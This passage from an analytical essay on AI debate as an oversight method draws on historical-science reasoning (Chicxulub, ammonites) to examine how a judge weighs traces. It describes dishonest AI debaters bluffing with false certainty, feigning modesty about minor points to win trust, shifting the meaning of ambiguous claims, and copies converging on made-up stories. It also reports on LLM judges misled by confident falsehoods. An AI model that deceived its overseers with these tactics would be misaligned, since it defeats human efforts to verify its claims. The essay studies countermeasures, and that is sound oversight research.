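Scientists used shocked quartz to decide between the two remaining hypotheses. In 1984, researchers reported that the boundary clay contained quartz grains with crossing sets of parallel fractures, which form only under enormous pressure. At the time, scientists knew of such grains only at meteorite craters and the sites of nuclear explosions. Fieldwork did not support the suggestion that violent eruptions could also produce them, and it weakened the claim that volcanoes could spread so much iridium around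 the world. Together, the iridium and the quartz convinced most scientists that a meteorite 10 to 15 kilometres wide had hit the Earth.

Cleland says the discovery of the Chicxulub crater was not the turning point, although people sometimes describe it that way. The crater is roughly 200 kilometres across and straddles the northern coast of Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula. A crater is evidence of an impact in one place, whereas iridium and shocked quartz in many countries are evidence of an impact with worldwide effects.

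Geologists would not have been surprised to find no crater. Oceans cover about 70 percent of the Earth's surface, and the movement of the sea floor would almost certainly have destroyed a crater there. Suppose that an impact has a 70 percent chance of leaving no crater to find. Without an impact, there would certainly be none. A failed search therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.7, which lowers the odds of an impact by only 30 percent. The ratio would be closer to 1 if researchers could also have missed a crater on land.

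Evidence of an impact did not show that the impact caused the extinction. The available fossils could not show whether species had died out within a few years or over as much as 500,000 years, and some suggested that species had been dying out well before the impact. Peter Ward looked for ammonites, a group of extinct shelled sea animals, in cliffs on the coast of northern Spain. The highest one he found was ten metres below the boundary, so he suspected that they had disappeared thousands of years before the impact. Later he searched a short distance up the coast, in France, and found plenty of ammonites right up to the boundary.

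Plant fossils showed a similar pattern. Pollen from flowering plants is abundant up to the clay and then disappears, and fern spores replace it. Ferns are among the first plants to colonise devastated ground, as botanists saw after the eruption of Mount St Helens. These studies persuaded most palaeontologists.

According to Cleland, most scientists had accepted the impact hypothesis for the extinction by 2011, although a few geologists still doubted that Chicxulub was the right crater. She regards even this consensus as provisional.

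### When several traces count as one

The iridium and the fractured quartz are much stronger evidence of an impact together than either is alone, because each would need a different alternative explanation. An unknown volcanic process that concentrated iridium would not also fracture quartz.

In general, the likelihood ratios of two traces, A and B, combine as follows:

ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B once A is known

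If the traces are independent, knowing about one trace doesn't change the likelihood ratio for another, so the ratios can be multiplied. Three traces with a ratio of 5 each give a combined ratio of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. A judge who starts at even odds ends up about 99.2 percent sure.

Now suppose that the three traces of the barn fire are the charring, an insurer's report and a newspaper article, and that the reporter copied the insurer. Once the judge knows the report's contents, the article will match them whatever caused the fire, so its ratio is 1. The total is 5 × 5 × 1 = 25, and the judge should be about 96.2 percent sure. The chance of being wrong is almost five times as high as it seemed when the judge counted the article as separate evidence.

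Even the possibility of copying is costly. Suppose that each document blames the hay 50 percent of the time if the hay was the cause and 10 percent of the time if it wasn't, which is a ratio of 5. If there is a one in two chance that the reporter copied the insurer, then after a report that blames the hay, the article will do so with probability

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 if the hay was the cause

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 if it was not

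The article's ratio falls from 5 to about 1.4, and the total for all three traces falls from 125 to about 34. Even if the chance of copying is only one in ten, the article's ratio is at most about 2.9. A debater who produces ten documents may therefore have added much less evidence than it seems, even if every document is genuine.

Only the errors in the traces have to be independent, as with jurors' votes. The traces themselves can be related. If the hay did ignite, the charring and the report agree because the same fire caused both.

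Cleland's concept of a last common cause, the most recent point in their history that several traces all share, helps tell these cases apart. If the last common cause is the fire itself, each trace is separate evidence about the fire. If it is something later, such as one neighbour's account that both the insurer and the reporter used, the documents are mainly evidence of what the neighbour said.

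### When the past leaves too little

In the 2000s, the philosopher Derek Turner was less hopeful than Cleland about reconstructing the past. He argued that researchers often face local underdetermination, meaning they have no evidence that can distinguish between rival explanations of a particular event. Even a good search may fail to settle the question, because natural processes may have destroyed the evidence needed. By Cleland's account, Turner thought such destruction was so common that we can infer little from overdetermination about our ability to know the past.

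Cleland replies that many processes degrade information without destroying it, and that better instruments can then recover it. Researchers found the Chicxulub crater under a kilometre of younger rock by detecting a circular pattern in the Earth's gravity. Other researchers inferred the sex of one *Tyrannosaurus rex* from a layer inside its leg bone that resembles one in egg-laying birds. In 2008, researchers found preserved pigment granules in a fossil feather, and by 2010 two teams had inferred the colour patterns of small feathered dinosaurs, though Turner had said that palaeontologists would never discover the colours of dinosaurs.

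These cases show that it is risky to call a question permanently unanswerable. We cannot tell from them how many questions can be answered, because successful recoveries become famous and nobody can count the events that left no trace. Cleland accepts that traces may eventually disappear altogether. Her conclusion that scientists can never rule out finding a smoking gun is little help to a judge who has to decide today.

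In *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, Sober and Steel (2013) approach the problem with two general theorems about mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The Markov chain convergence theorem applies to processes in which each state depends only on the one before it. Under certain conditions, the present state of such a process eventually becomes almost independent of its starting state. The data processing inequality implies that if the past affects the present only through an intermediate stage, the present can't contain more information about the past than that stage did.

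A simple example shows how quickly this can happen. Imagine a record that says whether the hay or a person started the fire. Clerks copy it repeatedly and discard each earlier version, and every copy has a 10 percent chance of switching the answer. After n copies, the record is right with probability

(1 + 0.8ⁿ) / 2

Some of the switches cancel out, but the record's accuracy still approaches that of a coin toss as the chain of copies gets longer. The last column of the table gives roughly how many such records, each with a separate chain of copies, a judge would need for the combined evidence to favour the truth by 125 to 1 on average.

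| Times copied | Record is right | Likelihood ratio | Separate records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 66% | 2.0 | 22 |
| 10 | 55% | 1.24 | 210 |
| 20 | 50.6% | 1.02 | 18,000 |

Cleland and her critics are partly arguing about whether the number of traces an event leaves outweighs the decay of each one. Even when each trace carries almost no information, an event can remain knowable if it left thousands of separate traces, but not if it left only a few. A better instrument can read information that is still in the rock, but by the data processing inequality, no analysis of the rock can restore information it has lost.

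The age of an event is only a rough guide to how much evidence remains, because some processes destroy information much faster than others. Shocked quartz can keep its fractures for 65 million years, while a footprint in a farmyard may disappear overnight.

Currie (2017), in *Hot Blooded Gluttons*, is more optimistic for a different reason. He observes that scientists sometimes develop rich and plausible accounts of the past even though traces are scarce. They can do this because past events depended on each other, so researchers can use what they have established about one event to support or challenge a hypothesis about another. Currie therefore thinks that accounts of historical science based on smoking guns, or on independent lines of evidence, leave out an important source of support.

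In the barn case, records might show that it had rained all week and that the farmer had stacked the hay the day before the fire. Neither fact is an effect of the fire, but both make self-ignition more likely. They support that explanation only if the judge has good reason to accept them. If the rain and the stacking date are also just claims by one debater, they fit the story because the debater chose them to fit.

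### What a judge could borrow

A judge could begin by asking which trace would be likely under one answer and unlikely under the other. Ash in the yard does not help, because any fire would leave it. Charring that is deepest at the centre of the stack is much better evidence. Asking this early may stop the debaters from spending most of their time on true, vivid facts that fit both answers equally well.

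If the debaters disagree about how likely a trace is under each answer, the question is often general enough to test. Archaeologists have compared the marks dogs leave when gnawing bones with those people leave when butchering animals with primitive tools, and they can use what they learn to interpret prehistoric bones. Similarly, a judge could ask someone to burn several haystacks, lighting some from outside and letting others heat up by themselves, and compare the charring. The judge still couldn't observe what caused the original fire, but would no longer have to take the debaters' word for the likelihood ratio.

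A judge could also ask each side to predict traces that nobody has examined yet. Philosophers disagree about how important predictions are in historical science, a dispute Rossetter surveys in *Prediction and Testing in Historical Natural Science*. Cleland thinks predictions mainly tell researchers where to look. In her view, Ward's French ammonites would have been just as good evidence if he had found them by accident. Turner (2013) replies in *Historical geology* that her view of what counts as a prediction is too narrow.

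In a debate, unlike in geology, predictions also stop debaters from picking the traces that suit their side, as long as neither side has seen the predicted traces. An independent person should then look for those traces, so that the result doesn't depend on a debater's report.

The judge should not treat every failed prediction as a refutation. Suppose the chance of finding ammonites right up to the boundary at any one cliff is 30 percent if the impact killed them, because many local conditions could have driven them away earlier, and 3 percent if they died out before the impact. Finding them multiplies the odds of the impact explanation by 10, while not finding them multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.97, or about 0.72. These numbers are invented, and Cleland doubts that anyone could assign even rough ones to Ward's prediction. But they illustrate why it was reasonable for Ward to keep looking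 after he found no ammonites near the boundary in Spain.

Vague predictions are harder to use. Some geologists think that ice covered the whole planet several times, more than 550 million years ago, and models suggested that such a freeze would have stopped sediment from forming. In 2002, a team found sediment in Omani rocks of the right age. Supporters could answer that the models rested on many uncertain assumptions, and that perhaps the ice had not covered everything. A judge should therefore ask debaters to state how probable a trace is under each answer before anyone looks for it.

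A dishonest debater that knows the hay ignited by itself can respond by predicting the same charring as the honest debater and claiming that arson would cause it too. The prediction then succeeds for both sides, so the judge has to rely instead on tests of how haystacks burn.

Finally, the judge could ask where each trace came from and whether any two share a source. Shared mistakes are a good clue. If a report and an article both misspell the farmer's name in the same unusual way, one writer probably copied the other, or both used the same document. If both describe the fire as large, the writers may agree because the fire was in fact large. Evolutionary biologists reason similarly. Useful features such as wings can evolve separately in similar conditions, so they are weak evidence that two species inherited them from a common ancestor. Shared features that bring no benefit, or even do harm,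 are better evidence.

An opponent has good reason to look for such links, because exposing one can reduce three pieces of evidence to two. But the honest side has to know about the link or be able to find it. The judge would also need to see the two documents, or at least verified quotations from them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Historical scientists examine the physical traces that an event left. After the Alvarezes reported unusually high iridium in a layer of clay, other laboratories measured the clay at other sites, and their results could have contradicted the report. A judge who only hears from a debater that a laboratory found iridium can't examine the clay or the measurements.

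Scientists can also look for more evidence. Ward moved his search to France when he was disappointed by the cliffs in Spain, and researchers kept looking for shocked quartz at volcanoes until they were satisfied. A debate normally ends after a fixed number of turns, and the judge can't send anyone to find more evidence. Developers could add an investigator who searches for traces at the judge's request, but a judge may choose poor questions, as judges did in the experiment with invented countries.

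When scientists find no smoking gun, they can leave a question open. In 1996, a team proposed that a meteorite from Mars contained traces of ancient microbes, and it later described tiny magnetic crystals in the rock as a smoking gun. The crystals looked just like those some bacteria make, and nobody knew of another natural process that could produce them. Most researchers still weren't convinced, partly because someone might yet discover a nonbiological process that makes such crystals, and partly because extensive tests had found no other trace that was as hard to explain without life. In 2002, Cleland described the hypothesis as viable but highly controversial. A debate judge would have had to pick a winner, unless the rules allowed the judge to abstain or give a probability.

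Scientists can also change the list of possible answers. When palaeontologists studied an even larger extinction about 250 million years ago, they first proposed rival causes for a single long event. Better dating then suggested two separate extinctions about 10 million years apart. Two debaters, one assigned to argue for a meteorite and the other for volcanoes, would have had no reason to mention that the question wrongly assumed a single extinction.

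The most important difference is that a debater selects traces for their effect on the verdict, while natural processes destroy traces regardless of which hypothesis they support. Erosion and the movement of the sea floor destroy a great deal, sometimes more of one kind of evidence than another, but geologists can study these processes and allow for them, as they did when they decided how much a missing crater would matter.

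## Confident false claims against honest uncertainty

When nobody can observe the disputed fact, an honest debater often has only enough evidence to call a claim probable. That debater may lose to a dishonest opponent, who can claim to be certain regardless of the evidence.

### Seventy percent against ninety-nine

Suppose that damp hay did cause the barn fire, and that the surviving evidence makes this 70 percent likely. Bob, the honest debater, says so. Alice says she is 99 percent sure that somebody set the barn alight. The judge starts at even odds, believes both numbers and treats them as separate pieces of evidence. The odds that hay was the cause are then

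70/30 × 1/99 ≈ 0.024

so the judge gives the true answer a probability of about 2 percent. A judge who averaged the two probabilities for hay, 70 percent and 1 percent, would end up at 35.5 percent, which is less extreme but still favours Alice.

A judge could instead ignore what the debaters say about their own confidence. That defeats Alice's bluff, but it also discards Bob's honest estimate and leaves the judge at the prior of 50 percent. Bob could match Alice by claiming to be 99 percent sure of hay, but the two claims would cancel out and return the judge to 50 percent. Bob would have misrepresented his evidence and gained nothing. As with the unseen coin, either debater can state any probability, regardless of the evidence.

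The judge was wrong to take the numbers at face value. If Alice would say "99 percent" whatever started the fire, her claim has a likelihood ratio of 1. Bob's admission of doubt might even count in his favour. If honest debaters admitted doubt in half of their debates and liars did so in a tenth, an admission would be evidence of honesty with a likelihood ratio of 5. But if judges rewarded such admissions, liars trained to win would start making them too.

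### Paying for accurate probabilities

A logarithmic scoring rule, like the one Michael and colleagues used for their judges, could also remove a debater's temptation to exaggerate. Scores are never above zero, and higher is better. The table shows the scores, calculated with natural logarithms, for several statements about the barn when the evidence justifies a 70 percent probability of hay.

| Stated probability of hay | Score if it was hay | Score if it was not | Expected score |
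|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.39 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1% | −4.61 | −0.01 | −3.23 |

Bob does best by saying 70 percent. If he claims 99 percent, his expected score falls from −0.61 to −1.39. By claiming that arson is 99 percent likely, Alice gives hay a 1 percent chance, which lowers her expected score far more.

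These are averages, and an exaggerated claim can easily score better in a single case. Seven times out of ten, the cause would turn out to be hay, and someone who had said 99 percent would score better than someone who had said 70. Detecting exaggeration with this rule takes many observed outcomes, and an unobservable fact provides none.

Developers could instead score the debaters against the judge's verdict, but the rule would then reward them for predicting that verdict. If judges side with Alice 90 percent of the time when she sounds certain, she scores best by reporting a 90 percent probability of arson, whatever started the fire. The estimates in prover-estimator debate have the same limit, because they are ultimately predictions of what the judge will say.

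A more promising option is to score debaters on the few cases that somebody later solves, perhaps because an arsonist confesses. Suppose that winning a debate is worth 1 point, and that Bob raises his chance of winning by 20 percentage points if he claims 99 percent instead of 70. The exaggeration costs him about 0.78 points of expected score, but only when someone solves the case. If investigators solve a fraction a of fires and developers multiply the score by a weight w, honesty pays when

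a × w × 0.78 > 0.2

If one fire in 100 is solved, w must be at least 26. If a is zero, no weight is large enough. The debaters also must not be able to tell which fires investigators are likely to solve, or they could exaggerate only about the others.

### People trust confidence until they see mistakes

People often take confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit that psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested this with fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that stocks given a 70 percent chance rose about 70 percent of the time. The other gave more extreme estimates than the results justified. In all three experiments, college students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

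Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), a press release on the research, adds that the advisers judged 24 stocks and got the same number right. Two thirds of the students would still rather have hired the overconfident adviser. In the third experiment, the adviser's confidence also affected students' estimates of how many stocks the adviser had judged correctly.

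Confidence can reduce credibility when a mistake comes to light. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments with courtroom testimony, which Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript. They found a witness who claimed to be absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted uncertainty. But when the witness got the time of a theft wrong by an hour and a half, they found the confident witness less credible than the uncertain one.

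In the second experiment, 103 people read conflicting testimony about a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. At first they believed the confident witness more. They then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, and now found the uncertain witness more credible.

This result is encouraging for debates about unobservable facts, because a mistake about something else was enough, and nobody had to find out what happened in the accident. The reaction also makes statistical sense. A witness who is right 70 percent of the time is 30 times as likely to make a given mistake as one who is right 99 percent of the time. A correct statement is only 1.4 times as likely from the more reliable witness, so it takes about ten correct statements to make up for one mistake. In later experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) found that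 people rely on a witness's confidence when they know nothing else about the witness, but override it once they can see whether it matches the facts.

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) varied whether people could see an adviser's mistakes. Participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, then received an estimate from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture. Confident advisers were 95 percent sure on average, and unconfident ones were 30 percent sure. Half of the advisers were right five times in a row, and the other half were wrong five times in a row.

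In the first study, 184 participants learned the correct weight after each guess. They rated advisers who were confident and wrong least credible, at 2.23 out of 5, compared with 2.84 for advisers who were unconfident and wrong. Among accurate advisers, the confident ones scored higher, at 4.00 compared with 3.67.

In a second study, some of the 377 participants got free feedback on the adviser, some got none, and the rest could buy it with lottery tickets. The table shows how far participants moved towards the adviser's estimate, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way.

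| Feedback | Confident adviser / unconfident adviser | Accurate adviser / inaccurate adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 / 0.63 (not significant) | 0.82 / 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 / 0.60 | 0.77 / 0.79 (not significant) |
| For sale | 0.77 / 0.54 | no significant difference |

People followed accurate advisers only when feedback was free. Otherwise they followed confident ones and did not penalize an adviser for five wrong answers in a row. Even with feedback, confident advisers who were wrong did not lose significantly more influence than unconfident ones who were wrong, although their credibility ratings fell.

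An adviser's confidence also discouraged people from checking. When participants could buy feedback, 53 percent of those with an unconfident adviser did so at least once, compared with 35 percent of those with a confident one. A debate judge with a limited number of checks might make the same mistake and use them on the debater who admits doubt.

More recent experiments with AI advisers also show how much people depend on feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI system. The system argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. After each conversation, participants could change their answer.

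When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the always-right system 67 percent of the time and the always-wrong one 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong system persuaded participants 48 percent of the time and the always-right one 38 percent. Jones and colleagues treat the two systems as equally persuasive in that condition. The questions were difficult (students in a preliminary test got 47 percent right), so participants could seldom tell from their own knowledge that the advice was bad.

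Trust in the AI advisers started high and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes. In an experiment that also included human advisers, participants trusted the AI advisers 83 percent of the time and the human advisers 65 percent of the time. Arguing for the truth gave advisers an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answers. These advisers had no opponent to refute them, so this result is only limited evidence against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

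It is unclear which judges would resist a bluff. Price and Stone found that people who enjoy thinking hard (those high in "need for cognition") liked the overconfident adviser more than other people did, but Jones and colleagues found that the same kind of people resisted persuasion best. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers consider moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. It also reports that advisers can seem more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more between predictions. A dishonest debater could do the same, admitting doubt about minor points to gain the judge's trust on the decisive one.

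### AI debaters that expect to win

A debater that confidently makes a false claim may sincerely overestimate its case rather than be bluffing. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 debates on policy questions between pairs drawn from ten AI models. After each of three speeches, the models privately stated their chance of winning.

Exactly one side wins each debate, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning should average 50 percent. The average was 72.9 percent after the opening speeches and rose to 83.3 percent by the end, although the models had by then read the other side's objections. In 61.7 percent of debates, both sides put their chances at 75 percent or higher at the end.

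Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves, which removed any reason to think one side was stronger. Average confidence still rose from 64.1 to 75.2 percent. When the models were told their chance of winning was 50 percent, their average confidence started at 50.0 percent but rose to 57.1 during the debate. College debaters in an earlier study were about as overconfident on average, at 65 percent, but individuals varied much more.

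The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better calibrated. The numbers also measure confidence about winning a policy debate, which may differ from confidence about a fact. Still, they suggest that an honest debater whose evidence supports 70 percent confidence could unintentionally claim more. Hearing the opponent's case may not correct the error.

### How AI judges respond to hedging

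Some AI judges penalise honest uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) asked five models to choose the right answer from pairs with one right and one wrong. The researchers then added phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" to the answers without changing their claims.

| Judge | Correct with no such phrases | Correct when the right answer was hedged and the wrong one confident | Correct when both were hedged |
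|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 52.2% | 78.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 63.4% | 81.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 75.8% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 90.3% | 93.1% |

When the right answer was hedged, all five judges did even worse if the wrong answer was stated plainly than if it expressed confidence. With plain wrong answers, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell to 46.8 percent and GPT-4o's to 88.3 percent. The most effective bluff against these judges would therefore be a flat assertion with no mention of confidence.

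The stronger models were less affected in this test, but GPT-4o did poorly in another, where it had a reference answer to compare with. It accepted 92.7 percent of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain but only 73.7 percent when they were hedged. Human judges in a similar test were almost unaffected, with 87.3 percent accuracy on plain answers and 87.0 percent on hedged ones. They also had the reference answer, so the result does not show that people would ignore hedging when they could not check anything.

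All five judges are old models. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) reports a more recent experiment that is closer to the debate between Alice and Bob. One AI system explained a correct answer neutrally, while another defended a falsehood forcefully and was not allowed to express doubt. Each made one statement, with a word limit that ranged from 30 to 300, and a third copy of the same model chose between them. Asked whether sharks can get cancer, for instance, the system defending the falsehood answered "Absolutely not" and credited sharks with a unique immune system.

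Agarwal and Khanna found that five small open-source models, acting as judges, often sided with the falsehood, sometimes with high confidence. They measured what share of a judge's total confidence went to wrong verdicts. For most models, this share was lowest when each side had 90 to 120 words. But the falsehoods came from a collection of common misconceptions, so the judges may have believed some of them already. The experiment had no version in which both sides were equally forceful, so it cannot show how much the confident tone contributed to the wrong verdicts.

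Something similar may happen when AI judges discuss a case. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests, from a few examples, that judges with a more dominant tone can pull the others towards a poorly supported verdict. However, Carro and colleagues found that in panels of identical models, judges in a correct minority readily gave way even when they had reported greater confidence beforehand.

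### Taking confidence out of the transcript

The last column of the table on hedging shows that judges were about as accurate when both answers were hedged as when neither was. This suggests that developers could remedy the problem by rewriting each debate so that both sides express the same level of confidence, or by removing phrases that express confidence or doubt.

This stops Alice from gaining by sounding certain, but the judge also loses Bob's estimate. That loss is acceptable if the debaters can show the evidence behind their claims, because the judge can then form an estimate from it. If they have no evidence to show, the judge has only the prior.

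### Letting debaters defend a probability

In a debate with two fixed answers, Bob has to argue that hay caused the fire, and any doubt he admits helps Alice. If he could defend "70 percent likely" as his answer instead, the judge would decide which probability the available evidence supports, and Bob could win without pretending to be certain.

A judge can partly check a stated probability, because it implies a certain amount of evidence. A judge who starts at even odds needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 99 to reach 99 percent, but only about 2.3 to reach 70 percent. If each trace doubles the odds, Alice needs a net of nearly seven traces in her favour to support 99 percent, and Bob needs little more than one to support 70 percent. The judge can ask Alice to produce those traces.

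Bob only has to dispute Alice's number, which is easier than proving that nobody lit the fire. He can ask what she has found that would be 99 times as likely if somebody lit the fire as if nobody did. If she has found only a petrol can, he can point out that most farms have one.

Prasad and Nguyen's results give some reason for caution. When each model could see the other's stated confidence, average confidence still rose from 63.5 to 74.2 percent, almost exactly as it had when the numbers were private. However, the models gained nothing by challenging each other's numbers, so the experiment did not test whether rewarding debaters for exposing exaggeration would reduce it.

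The debaters may also disagree about how likely each cause was before the judge considers the evidence. If deliberate fires are nine times as common as self-ignition in barns of this kind, evidence that favours self-ignition by 7 to 3 raises its probability to only about 21 percent. The debaters could settle this disagreement with records of other fires, as long as they agree on which fires are comparable. Without records or surviving traces, neither could support their numbers.

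### Allowing "cannot be determined"

The judge could also be allowed to rule that the evidence does not settle the question. How well this works depends on the reward. Suppose both debaters receive half a point for such a ruling, so the game remains zero-sum. A debater who expects to win less than half the time would then prefer that ruling. Alice, with a weak case for arson, would argue that nobody can know what happened that night, and a timid judge might agree even when good evidence pointed to hay as the cause.

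A better version lets a debater defend "cannot be determined" as an answer against an opponent who disagrees. The rules have to define that answer, for example by counting a question as undetermined if all the available evidence leaves both answers with at least a 10 percent chance. The barn fire question meets that standard because the evidence leaves one answer at 70 percent and the other at 30 percent. Bob can correctly say that it cannot be determined, and Alice has to show evidence strong enough to refute him.

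This puts the burden of proof on Alice, who can meet it more easily because one strong trace would refute Bob. If she has access to all the surviving evidence and shows no such trace, the judge can treat its absence like the missing photograph of the coin, unless Alice can invent evidence that the judge cannot inspect.

Judges also need to know how reliable their verdicts are to decide when to abstain. Under a rule like that of Parrish and colleagues, which made it best to abstain when the chance of being right was below 75 percent, even the most confident judgments in the study of unfamiliar technologies would score no better on average than abstaining. Judges who trusted their confidence would give many verdicts they should have withheld.

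Debate itself may help with this. Khan and colleagues found that human judges' confidence matched their accuracy better after debate than after consultancy, and that judges remained more accurate after debate however strictly the researchers excluded uncertain verdicts. But those judges had verified quotations, so they could base their confidence on something other than how sure the debaters sounded.

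## Cross-examination and consistency as substitutes for checking

A judge who has only the debaters' statements can look for contradictions without access to the disputed fact. Suppose Alice, an AI debater, says that a stranger carried petrol into the barn. She contradicts herself if she first says he did this at nine o'clock and later says eleven. She contradicts what the judge already knows if she says that moonlight lit his face on a night when the calendar shows a new moon. Two copies of Alice who answer separately may also contradict each other, if one says that he came on foot and the other that he drove.

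A contradiction shows that something in the account is wrong, but consistency is much weaker evidence that the account is true, because a false story can also be consistent. If an account of the night consists of ten yes-or-no details, there are 1,024 possible versions. A judge who already knows four of the details can rule out all but 64, and 63 of those contain at least one false detail. Looking for contradictions therefore helps only if liars find them hard to avoid, which is one of the four ways to avoid the coin proof's conclusion.

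### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination to their debates because dishonest debaters were evasive. They ignored questions, pretended not to understand and asked a question of their own, or kept repeating the most persuasive part of their case. Even when the rules made them commit to a specific claim, they could decide afterwards what it meant.

A dishonest debater counting the primes up to 10 might say, for instance, that three are no larger than 5 and two lie "between 5 and 10", for a total of five. If "between" excludes 5, the second claim is false, because only 7 qualifies. If it includes 5, the claim is true, but the debater has counted 5 twice. The debater can wait to see which step the opponent attacks and then choose the meaning that makes that step correct.

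Something similar happened in the physics debates, where one debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg displaces more water and the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, which does displace more water as it sinks, or the ice together with its air, which does not. The honest debater had a few hundred characters to explain that the argument switched between these meanings, and judges did not reliably follow the explanation.

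Under the new rule, a debater picks an earlier claim and writes a short question about it. A copy of the opponent, restored to the point just after it wrote that claim, then answers. The copy hasn't seen which step is being challenged, so it can't choose a meaning for the claim that suits the defense of that step. The questioner may repeat this roughly ten times and show the judge whichever answer is most useful.

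If a debater's copies all give the same meaning, the honest side knows which step is false and attacks it. If they give different meanings, the honest side shows the judge the conflict. For example, if the copies give one meaning 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, ten questions would produce at least one conflict about 65 percent of the time. A copy may also refuse to commit to a meaning, but the honest side can quote the refusal if the debater later relies on the claim.

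In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are far too long to write out in a debate. The honest side can ask about any small piece of a huge argument, as if the opponent had written it all down beforehand. But the proof still ends with the judge checking one step of a computation. In the barn case, cross-examination can establish exactly what Alice claims about the stranger, but the judge still can't check whether he existed.

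Barnes and colleagues thought the method was promising after trying it on several examples, but suspected that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat it. They were also unsure how it would affect training. Each copy has to agree with the other copies on its side while staying unpredictable to an opponent that is the same system. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates lose unless they choose the same move but cannot secretly agree on one. They thought this game had no equilibrium, so the debaters' behaviour might never settle.

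People can't be copied, so one suggestion was to have them play in teams of two. One member leaves the room and later answers the same question as their teammate, after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. A reader proposed that a team should lose whenever its members answer a yes-or-no question differently, but pointed out that honest teammates could also lose this way if the question was obscure enough.

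### Two witnesses and ten details

A judge therefore needs to know how often honest people disagree. Suppose two witnesses say that they watched the stranger cross the yard. The judge questions them apart about ten details, such as whether he wore a hat and whether the dog barked. If they are telling the truth, their answers on each detail match with probability 0.95, since people misremember. If they are lying and have prepared nothing beyond the main story, each detail matches with probability 0.5. The chances of matching on all ten are

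0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 for truthful witnesses

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 for unprepared liars

Pairs of truthful witnesses are about 600 times as likely to agree on everything as lying pairs. But 40 percent of truthful pairs disagree about something, so it is better for a judge to count the matches than to reject every pair that disagrees at all.

| Details that match | Chance if truthful | Chance if lying unprepared | Likelihood ratio |
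|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0.1% | 613 |
| 9 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| 8 | 7.5% | 4.4% | 1.7 |
| 7 | 1% | 12% | 0.09 |

Eight matches are still weak evidence for the witnesses, while seven are strong evidence against them. The judge learns this without seeing the yard or knowing the answer to any of the questions.

The figures hold only if the liars are unprepared. If they have agreed on all ten details beforehand, they match as often as truthful witnesses do, so full agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. Even if only one lying pair in ten has rehearsed, liars match on every detail about 6 percent of the time, and the ratio falls from 613 to about 10. Courts can try to keep witnesses apart and ask questions that nobody would think to rehearse.

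### Copies that invent the same story

Two copies of an AI model can give matching stories without communicating, because they share the same training and tendencies and so may fill the same gap in the same way. If asked which hand held the petrol can, both may say the right, because most people are right-handed. If the copies always choose the answer to which they assign the highest probability, they will match on all ten details every time. Truthful witnesses do so only 60 percent of the time, so full agreement between such copies is no evidence that they are telling the truth.

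Adding randomness to the copies' answers would make details they invent on the spot differ more often. Using different models may also help, though models trained on similar text can share many habits. The judge could estimate how much they share by asking the models to invent a story of this kind and counting how often each detail matches. If they choose the right hand nine times out of ten when inventing, their agreement on that detail is almost no evidence that it is true. However, training could teach debaters to coordinate in a way that this test would miss.

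*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, sets a stricter standard for what a judge may count as evidence. A check counts only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI system answers. Questions that merely ask for clarification don't qualify. In the paper's example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and checks it against fixed records of speakers and rooms. If the schedule has any conflicts, this check finds one with probability at least 1/J.

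Questioning copies about the stranger doesn't meet this standard, because the judge has no fixed record to compare with the answers, and the chance of exposing a lie depends on how well the liar has prepared. The judge could know a minimum chance of exposure only if something limited the copies' ability to agree on the same false story.

The random draws in doubly-efficient debate also rely on questioning independent copies, because each side gets part of the random number from a copy of the other. Holland and colleagues add a consistency check across several rounds of that protocol, because a debater can bias every estimate by too little for a single check to detect. With K equal to 1, for example, the judge accepts an estimate within 1/600 of the average human answer. A lasting bias shows up over many rounds, but only when the estimates are compared with the oracle's answers.

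### A camera that shows the wrong picture

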